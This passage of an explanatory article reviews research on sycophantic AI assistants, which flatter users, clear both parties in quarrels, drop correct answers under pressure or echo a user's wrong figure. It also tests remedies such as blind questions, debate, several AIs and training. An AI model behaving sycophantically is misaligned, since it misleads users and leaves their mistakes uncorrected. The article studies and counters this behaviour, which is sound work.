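People may also take an assistant's support as a neutral judgement, whereas they can allow for a friend's loyalty. Stanford University (2026) describes a user who had pretended to his girlfriend for two years that he was unemployed. The model replied that his actions, "while unconventional", seemed to come from a genuine desire to understand the relationship. In one experiment where people imagined a quarrel, approving replies had a stronger effect on those who thought the adviser was objective.

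An assistant that finds every user unjustified may also leave out relevant considerations, namely the user's own good reasons. This is a reason to prefer an assistant that sets out both people's reasons, but Cheng and colleagues did not test one.

### Telling both sides they are right

The test described earlier, in which a model judges the same quarrel from each person's point of view, lets researchers catch some errors without deciding who was at fault. If at least one of the two people was at fault, a model that clears both has made a mistake.

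*ELEPHANT* tested 11 models and found that they told both people they were not at fault in 48% of moral conflicts. Naveed and Fain ran the same kind of test on their four versions of GPT-5.4-mini, using 1,591 conflicts.

| Version | Cleared both people |
|---|---|
| Objective | 19.4% |
| Ordinary, no special instructions | 24.6% |
| Mildly sycophantic | 40.7% |
| Strongly sycophantic | 62.7% |

In some of these quarrels, neither person may have been at fault, so even a perfect model might not score zero. Comparing the versions is more informative, because they all judged the same quarrels. The mildly sycophantic version's instructions allowed it to raise concerns gently after affirming what was reasonable in the user's view, but it still cleared both people far more often than the ordinary version. Telling a model to be supportive in manner can evidently change its verdict too.

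### Opinions and emails

The four versions differed even more in factual accuracy under pressure. Accuracy ranged from 81.9% for the objective version to 8.7% for the strongly sycophantic one, and the mildly sycophantic one scored 44.7%. Naveed and Fain then tested whether these differences affected what people thought and wrote.

In the opinion study, the 200 participants changed their opinion ratings in 36.1% of discussions with the objective version, 37.7% with the ordinary one, 35.7% with the mildly sycophantic one and 38.9% with the strongly sycophantic one. These rates did not differ significantly.

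The objective version shifted opinions towards disagreement with the policy proposals by 0.36 points on a five-point scale, compared with the ordinary version. This could happen if most people started out in favour and the assistant raised objections. The shift doesn't show that their opinions improved, because nobody can mark an opinion on the four-day week as correct.

People's confidence fell in 13.9% of discussions with the objective version of the assistant, 3.6% with the ordinary version and 9.7% with the strongly sycophantic version. Drops in confidence therefore did not become steadily rarer as the assistant agreed more. The overall difference between versions was not quite statistically significant after a correction for testing several outcomes (p = 0.056).

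Another 198 people wrote two emails, a complaint to a shop about the wrong headphones and a complaint to a property manager about noisy neighbours. They wrote a first draft alone, received at least two rounds of feedback from an AI assistant and revised the draft themselves. GPT-5.6 Sol then scored every draft from 0 to 5 on criteria from an English test, without being told which assistant had given feedback or whether the draft was first or final.

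| Version | Average gain from first to final draft | Difference in final score from the ordinary version (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | 0.34 | +0.03 (−0.13 to 0.18) |
| Ordinary | 0.29 | |
| Mildly sycophantic | 0.32 | +0.04 (−0.12 to 0.20) |
| Strongly sycophantic | 0.24 | +0.04 (−0.11 to 0.19) |

The differences in final scores take account of the quality of the first draft. All four groups improved, but no group revised without AI.

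Blind grading has a clear advantage over asking users, because users in the opinion study rated the objective version as less respectful and less satisfying. That preference may help sycophancy persist. But the grader was a language model from the same developer as the assistant, so the two may share some preferences in writing style.

The large gap in factual accuracy had little chance to affect either task, because it appeared when a user kept pushing a false claim. The opinions had no right answers, and the feedback mostly concerned things like clarity and tone. On factual questions with no stated view, all four versions were about equally accurate. The emails may also have been too easy, since 64% of the writers rated their English as advanced. The paper reports only averages over all drafts, so we can't tell whether sycophantic feedback held back people with weak first drafts.

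### Could 200 people have revealed a moderate effect?

Each study had about 200 people and four versions, so only about 50 people used each version. If the true difference between two versions is half a standard deviation, which psychologists usually call a medium effect, a simple comparison of two groups that size has about a 70% chance of giving a statistically significant result. Correcting for comparing all four versions with each other lowers that chance.

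The study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 16 to 19 percentage points between two versions in how often people changed their opinions. The exact figure depends on how similar each person's three discussions were. The study would have had only about a 50% to 60% chance of detecting a smaller difference, such as a rise from 37% to 50%.

People's opinions became stronger in 28.3% of discussions with the ordinary version and 19.0% with the objective one. A rough 95% interval for this difference runs from −2 to 21 points, so the true difference could be zero or substantial.

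The email study was more precise because it adjusted for the first drafts when comparing the final ones. Its intervals imply an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.22 points. That is small on a five-point scale but about three quarters of the average improvement of 0.30, so one assistant could have been considerably more useful than another without the study detecting it.

The intervals reported for Cheng and colleagues' live-chat experiment imply that, with 50 people in each group instead of about 400, it would have had almost a 90% chance of detecting the effect on feeling right, but only about a 25% chance of detecting the effect on willingness to repair. The lack of significant differences in Naveed and Fain's studies is therefore weak evidence against a moderate effect on people's decisions.

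### Asking the user again later

Asking users to judge the advice later avoids some of these problems, because it doesn't require a crowd or a grader. A follow-up would also show whether they had acted on the advice. *Tailored to you* (2026) summarises a 2025 study by Luettgau and colleagues in which people had a 20-minute conversation with an AI about matters such as health, careers and relationships, and later reported following its advice. People can follow advice without being glad of it, so researchers would have to ask about both.

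*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) has much of the design needed to compare regret with and without advice. Participants decided how much of a possible £97 lottery prize to give to a malaria charity after talking to ChatGPT, another person or nobody. Those who received advice stated a preference first, and neither kind of advice changed how much people gave. Most of Conlon and Schwardmann's 30 tasks also had no agreed right answer and included a group without AI. Either team could have compared regret by asking people a month later whether they would make the same choice again.

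Regret is a less reliable guide in quarrels. If an assistant convinces the designer that the client was unreasonable, she may never apologise, lose his business and still believe a year later that she was right. She would then feel no regret partly because of the advice. Researchers could reduce this problem by also asking the client, and by comparing how often such working relationships continue with and without the assistant's advice.

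## What keeps advice corrective when the user is wrong?

Asking users later whether they regret a decision can reveal harm only after it has happened. The most dependable way to prevent sycophantic confirmation is to get the assistant's answer before telling it the user's answer. Other remedies add opposing evidence, bring in more advisers or change the model itself. Most tests of these remedies examine the assistant's replies, and few measure whether users corrected their mistakes.

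### Ask without giving the answer

An assistant can't adopt a figure it has never received, so the designer could simply leave her 18,000 out of the message.

In *Ask Don't Tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) tested how much the wording of a message affects sycophancy in the reply. They took 40 yes-or-no questions, such as whether couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds, and turned each into ten statements that affirmed or denied the same claim. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 replied to all the questions and statements, and two models graded the replies for sycophancy, which included excessive agreement, flattery and similar faults. Replies to questions scored close to zero, while replies to statements scored 24 percentage points higher. Scores were higher still when the user claimed to believe or be convinced of the statement.

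Rewriting a statement as a question reduced sycophancy more than telling the model not to be sycophantic. The published coefficients imply that the instruction cut the odds of a higher sycophancy score by about 46%. Having the model restate the claim as a question before answering cut them by about 62%. The odds fell by about 81% when a separate model did the rewriting and passed on only the question.

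The experiment can't show whether the rewriting would correct anyone's mistake, because the topics had no right answers and no users took part. A neutral-sounding question such as "Is the total 18,000?" can also still contain the mistake, and Yao and colleagues found that merely mentioning a wrong answer can push a model towards it. Asking "What is the total?" avoids this.

### Put the same question twice

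Suppose the designer opens three new chats and pastes the same profit and tax schedule into each. In the first she gives no figure of her own, in the second she says she got 18,000, and in the third she says 11,000. The table shows how four assistants might reply.

| Her message | Judges on the facts | Follows her view | Makes the same mistake | Always objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No figure | 11,000 | 11,000 | 18,000 | 11,000 |
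| "I got 18,000" | 11,000 | 18,000 | 18,000 | 11,000 |
| "I got 11,000" | 11,000 | 11,000 | 18,000 | 13,000 |

If the assistant confirms both 18,000 and 11,000, she learns nothing about her tax from its confirmations. Only the reply to the message without a figure is independent of her view, so she should check its working against the schedule. If all three replies give 18,000, her view didn't affect them, but the total is still wrong. An assistant that always objects seems candid as long as she is wrong, and she would notice the problem only if she presented the right total as her own and it objected to that too.

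A model can answer the same message differently each time, so comparing one reply to a message that includes the user's figure with one reply to a message that omits it may mislead her. If she sent each version ten times and got 18,000 seven times with her figure and once without it, chance alone would produce a gap that large only about 2% of the time.

She should also check whether the AI has dropped a warning it gave earlier. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* found that with reasoning mode on, correct replies became uncertain less often, but uncertain replies changed to the user's wrong answer more often.

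Software could run the comparison automatically. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, the researchers gave a model the verdict of a fresh copy of itself that had not been told which party in a dispute was the user. This reduced sycophancy far more than instructions did. But GPT-4.1 accepted the copy's verdict in 83% of cases when it favoured the user and 76% when it did not. Showing the copy's reply directly to the user would avoid this filtering. Either way, the developer pays for an extra reply and the user waits longer.

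Asking the assistant to ignore the figure is a poor substitute for a new chat. In a related test, the researchers told GPT-4.1 to answer as if it had not been given a person's race or gender. The instruction made its answers less like those of a copy that had not been given these details. A new chat helps only if the assistant has no memory of the earlier one.

### What a blind question leaves out

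Hiding the user's view from the assistant can remove useful information. In the tests by Lopez and colleagues, an expert's reasoning considerably improved the models' lists of diagnoses. The candid chatbot in the debugging experiment could correct students' misconceptions partly because it received a list of them.

Users can keep most of the benefit of corrective advice by including every relevant fact and leaving out their own conclusion. The designer can mention that 5,000 of her profit is exempt without saying what she thinks she owes. This works less well when the mistake has already influenced which facts the user reports, as when a doctor who suspects heartburn records mainly the symptoms that fit it.

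She could also ask for an independent answer first and then reveal her own, so that the assistant can explain where she went wrong. But models often abandon a right answer when a user objects in this way. If the assistant switches to 18,000 without pointing to a new fact or an error in its working, she should not treat the switch as a correction.

A better way to settle a disagreement with an assistant is to open a new chat and ask it to judge between the two answers, without saying whose they are. *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) compared this with objecting in the original chat. It measured how often a model accepted the opposing answer when its own was wrong, minus how often it did so when its own was right. This difference was largest, at 24.6 percentage points, when the model judged between the answers in a new chat. A casual but confident objection changed the model's answer 84.5%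 of the time, but it overturned right answers as well as wrong ones.

### Record both answers and compare them

An interface could store the user's answer, get the AI's answer separately and then compare the two. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) examined a version of this in *Beyond AI advice*. If the first person and the AI agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person, who sees neither answer, breaks the tie.

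The researchers simulated the procedure with more than 41,000 judgments from ten existing datasets, including the melanoma study described earlier. The procedure was right 4.45 percentage points more often than people who received the AI's advice and decided for themselves (95% interval 3.73 to 5.27). The table shows how often each procedure ended with the right answer after a disagreement.

| | Person decides after seeing the AI's advice | Second person breaks the tie |
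|---|---|---|
| AI right, first person wrong | 34% | 71% |
| AI wrong, first person right | 80% | 47% |

People who saw correct advice that contradicted them still kept their wrong answer about two thirds of the time, so showing them the disagreement is often not enough to correct a mistake. Tie-breakers, who had no earlier answer to defend, did worse when the AI was wrong, but this mattered less because the AI was right in 77% of cases.

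The procedure needs a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset, and that person has to be reasonably good at the task. It did worse than advice with explanations in three comparisons on fake hotel reviews, where people working alone were right only 51.1% of the time.

The tie-break procedure also depends on the AI not knowing the first person's answer. Per 100 cases in these data, the AI correctly contradicted the person in about 21 and wrongly in about 13. At the rates in the table, tie-breakers would get about 21 of these 34 cases right. An AI that always echoed the first person would never trigger a tie-break, so only the 13 people who started out right would finish right. Even with an independent AI, the procedure misses any mistake that the person and the AI share. Such mistakes made up about one decision in ten in the melanoma study.

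### Make the case for both answers

The designer could ask for the strongest case against her view instead of hiding it. There is little direct evidence that such requests improve decisions. The survival-task training taught people to ask for criticism, but their final rankings did not improve significantly.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate between AIs more directly. People chose between two statements about an unfamiliar technology, such as supersonic aircraft, then read a debate in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each argued for one of the statements, and chose again. The debaters did not know the reader's first choice. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When people instead questioned a single AI assigned to argue for one statement, right or wrong, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

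The advantage of debate is less certain than it appears from these figures. The percentages are consistent with groups of about 92 and 80 people, which would put the 95% interval for the difference in final accuracy at roughly −6 to 24 points. The debate group also started below 50%, so people who merely guessed again would have improved on average. The experiment compared debate with a single AI advocate rather than a candid assistant, so it doesn't show that debate is better than honest advice.

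Even so, the designer could borrow the idea by asking for the best case for 18,000 and the best case for 11,000, without saying which figure is hers. Leaving out the assistant's verdict may not help by itself. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) compared an AI that made recommendations with one that did not. People were no better at telling right from wrong with one design than with the other, though the recommendations changed how much evidence they required before deciding.

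### Disagreement has to depend on the evidence

An assigned critic always argues against the user, even when the user is right. Suppose the question in the earlier example, where 60 of 100 people start right, has only two possible answers. People accept right advice 55% of the time and wrong advice 44% of the time. A critic that always recommends the opposite answer would correct 22 of the 40 people who started wrong and mislead about 26 of the 60 who started right. About 56 would finish right, compared with 64 without AI and 75 with an independent assistant.

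People who know that the critic always objects should consider only its reasons, not the fact that it objected. In this example, the critic would do better than no AI only if people who started right gave in less than 30% of the time. The rule-finding experiment is also a reason for caution, because random examples helped people more than examples chosen to disprove their guesses.

An AI may make a better critic than a colleague. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) reviews research in which people assigned to play devil's advocate struggled to argue for views they did not hold. It also describes an earlier experiment in which an AI devil's advocate improved groups' risk predictions under some conditions.

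Telling a model not to be sycophantic can also make it contradict users automatically. By default, GPT-4.1 favoured the user's side in the self-blinding disputes by an average of 9.3 on a log-odds scale. When told not to be sycophantic, it favoured the other party by 5.9. Much of this shift would have counted as an improvement in a test where every user was wrong.

*Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) reports a small test of a model steered towards a devil's-advocate persona by changing its internal activity. The model was given eight true and eight false claims. On a strict count, it answered correctly on six of each and left the other four unresolved. So it did not simply reject whatever the user said, but it sometimes failed to settle basic facts, such as whether water is an element.

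### Ask several AIs

If one assistant might repeat a user's mistake, the designer could consult others. Tsuchiya and Baba tested panels of one, three or five AIs. Participants predicted people's incomes, whether defendants would reoffend, or whether someone on a speed date would want to meet their partner again. Each participant made 50 predictions and could revise each after reading the AIs' advice. Every AI was right in exactly 70% of cases.

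People made better final predictions with advice from three AIs than from one in two of the three tasks. Average accuracy on incomes was 73.7% with three AIs and 70.6% with one, and median accuracy on dating was 68% with three and 64% with one. The differences for reoffending were not significant. Accuracy with five AIs was not significantly higher than with one in any task.

Agreement among the AIs strongly affected whether people followed their advice. The table covers cases where most of a three-AI panel contradicted the person's first answer.

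| Task | Corrected a wrong answer: unanimous panel | Corrected a wrong answer: split panel | Kept a right answer: unanimous panel | Kept a right answer: split panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 90% | 46% | 21% | 60% |
| Reoffending | 54% | 31% | 42% | 75% |
| Dating | 59% | 37% | 32% | 65% |

People followed unanimous panels more often than split ones, whether the panels were right or wrong. The rates for correcting wrong answers and keeping right ones add up to between 91% and 111%, close to the 100% we would expect from people who can't tell good advice from bad. Following unanimous panels could still help, because they were right more often.

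When a panel of three AIs split, people became less confident, but their accuracy still improved after the advice. With five AIs, accuracy improved after a four-to-one split but not after a three-to-two split, perhaps because a nearly even division gave people little guidance. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of dissent, because the researchers did not assign it at random and AIs probably disagree more on difficult cases.

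The AIs in this experiment never received the participant's first answer. Three chatbots that have all received the designer's figure of 18,000 are much less independent. If they hadn't seen it, they might make different mistakes, with one skipping a band and another misreading a rate. But any chatbot that repeats her figure will give the same wrong total, and the chatbots may well do this on the same questions because they were trained on similar text and similar preference ratings.

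Suppose users ask three models to check a figure, and 60% of users start with the right one. Each model endorses a right figure 90% of the time and a wrong figure 40% of the time. If the models' errors were independent, three endorsements would raise the chance that the figure is right from 60% to 94%. If the models always endorsed the same figures, three endorsements would raise it only to 77%, the same as one.

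One model that has not seen the figure can provide better evidence than all three. If it reaches the user's figure 85% of the time when the figure is right and 5% of the time when it is wrong, a match raises the chance that the figure is right to 96%.

Letting the AIs discuss the question first could make them even less independent. Carro and colleagues found that when panels of similar judges deliberated, a minority with the right answer gave it up more often than a minority with the wrong answer adopted the right one. The reverse was true in diverse panels. A user who consults several assistants should therefore ask each one separately, without sharing her own answer or another assistant's.

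### Change the model

Developers can also train models to resist a user's wrong answer. An early attempt, *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023), found that models endorsed a user's false sums even when they could otherwise identify them as wrong. Further training on artificial examples reduced this. It worked best when the researchers removed claims that the model could not already identify as true or false, presumably because a model can't learn to put facts before opinions from such claims.

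Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026), in *Pressure, What Pressure?*, tried to reward resistance to pressure without teaching models to ignore evidence. Their training gave separate rewards for resisting pressure, staying faithful to the supplied context, holding a consistent position, avoiding undue agreement and getting the facts right. Across five models, this training reduced sycophancy on every measure. On one outside benchmark, it cut the effect of a suggested answer by up to 17 percentage points, even though the training did not include that form of pressure.

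The separate reward for using context matters because other methods, such as the one Shapira and colleagues tried, can also make a model less responsive to good information. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) argues that remedies should preserve a model's ability to change its answer for good reasons. Bhalla and Gligorić report more success with a prompt that makes the model consider what it would answer under the opposite assumption. The prompt brought sycophancy close to zero while the model still responded to evidence.

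None of these tests measured users' decisions. The debugging experiment did, but its candid chatbot had help from a model with access to the solutions. Naveed and Fain made the assistant more accurate under pressure by changing only its instructions, but neither of their tasks measured whether people abandoned a wrong answer. The effect of the added accuracy on users' mistakes is still unknown.

People also have to keep using a candid model for it to correct them. Naveed and Fain's participants liked and trusted the objective version less than the ordinary one. In the earlier example of 100 people doing a sum, the candid assistant had a corrective value of 18 and the sycophantic one 10. The candid assistant would lose that advantage if 44% of people stopped consulting it and used no AI instead.
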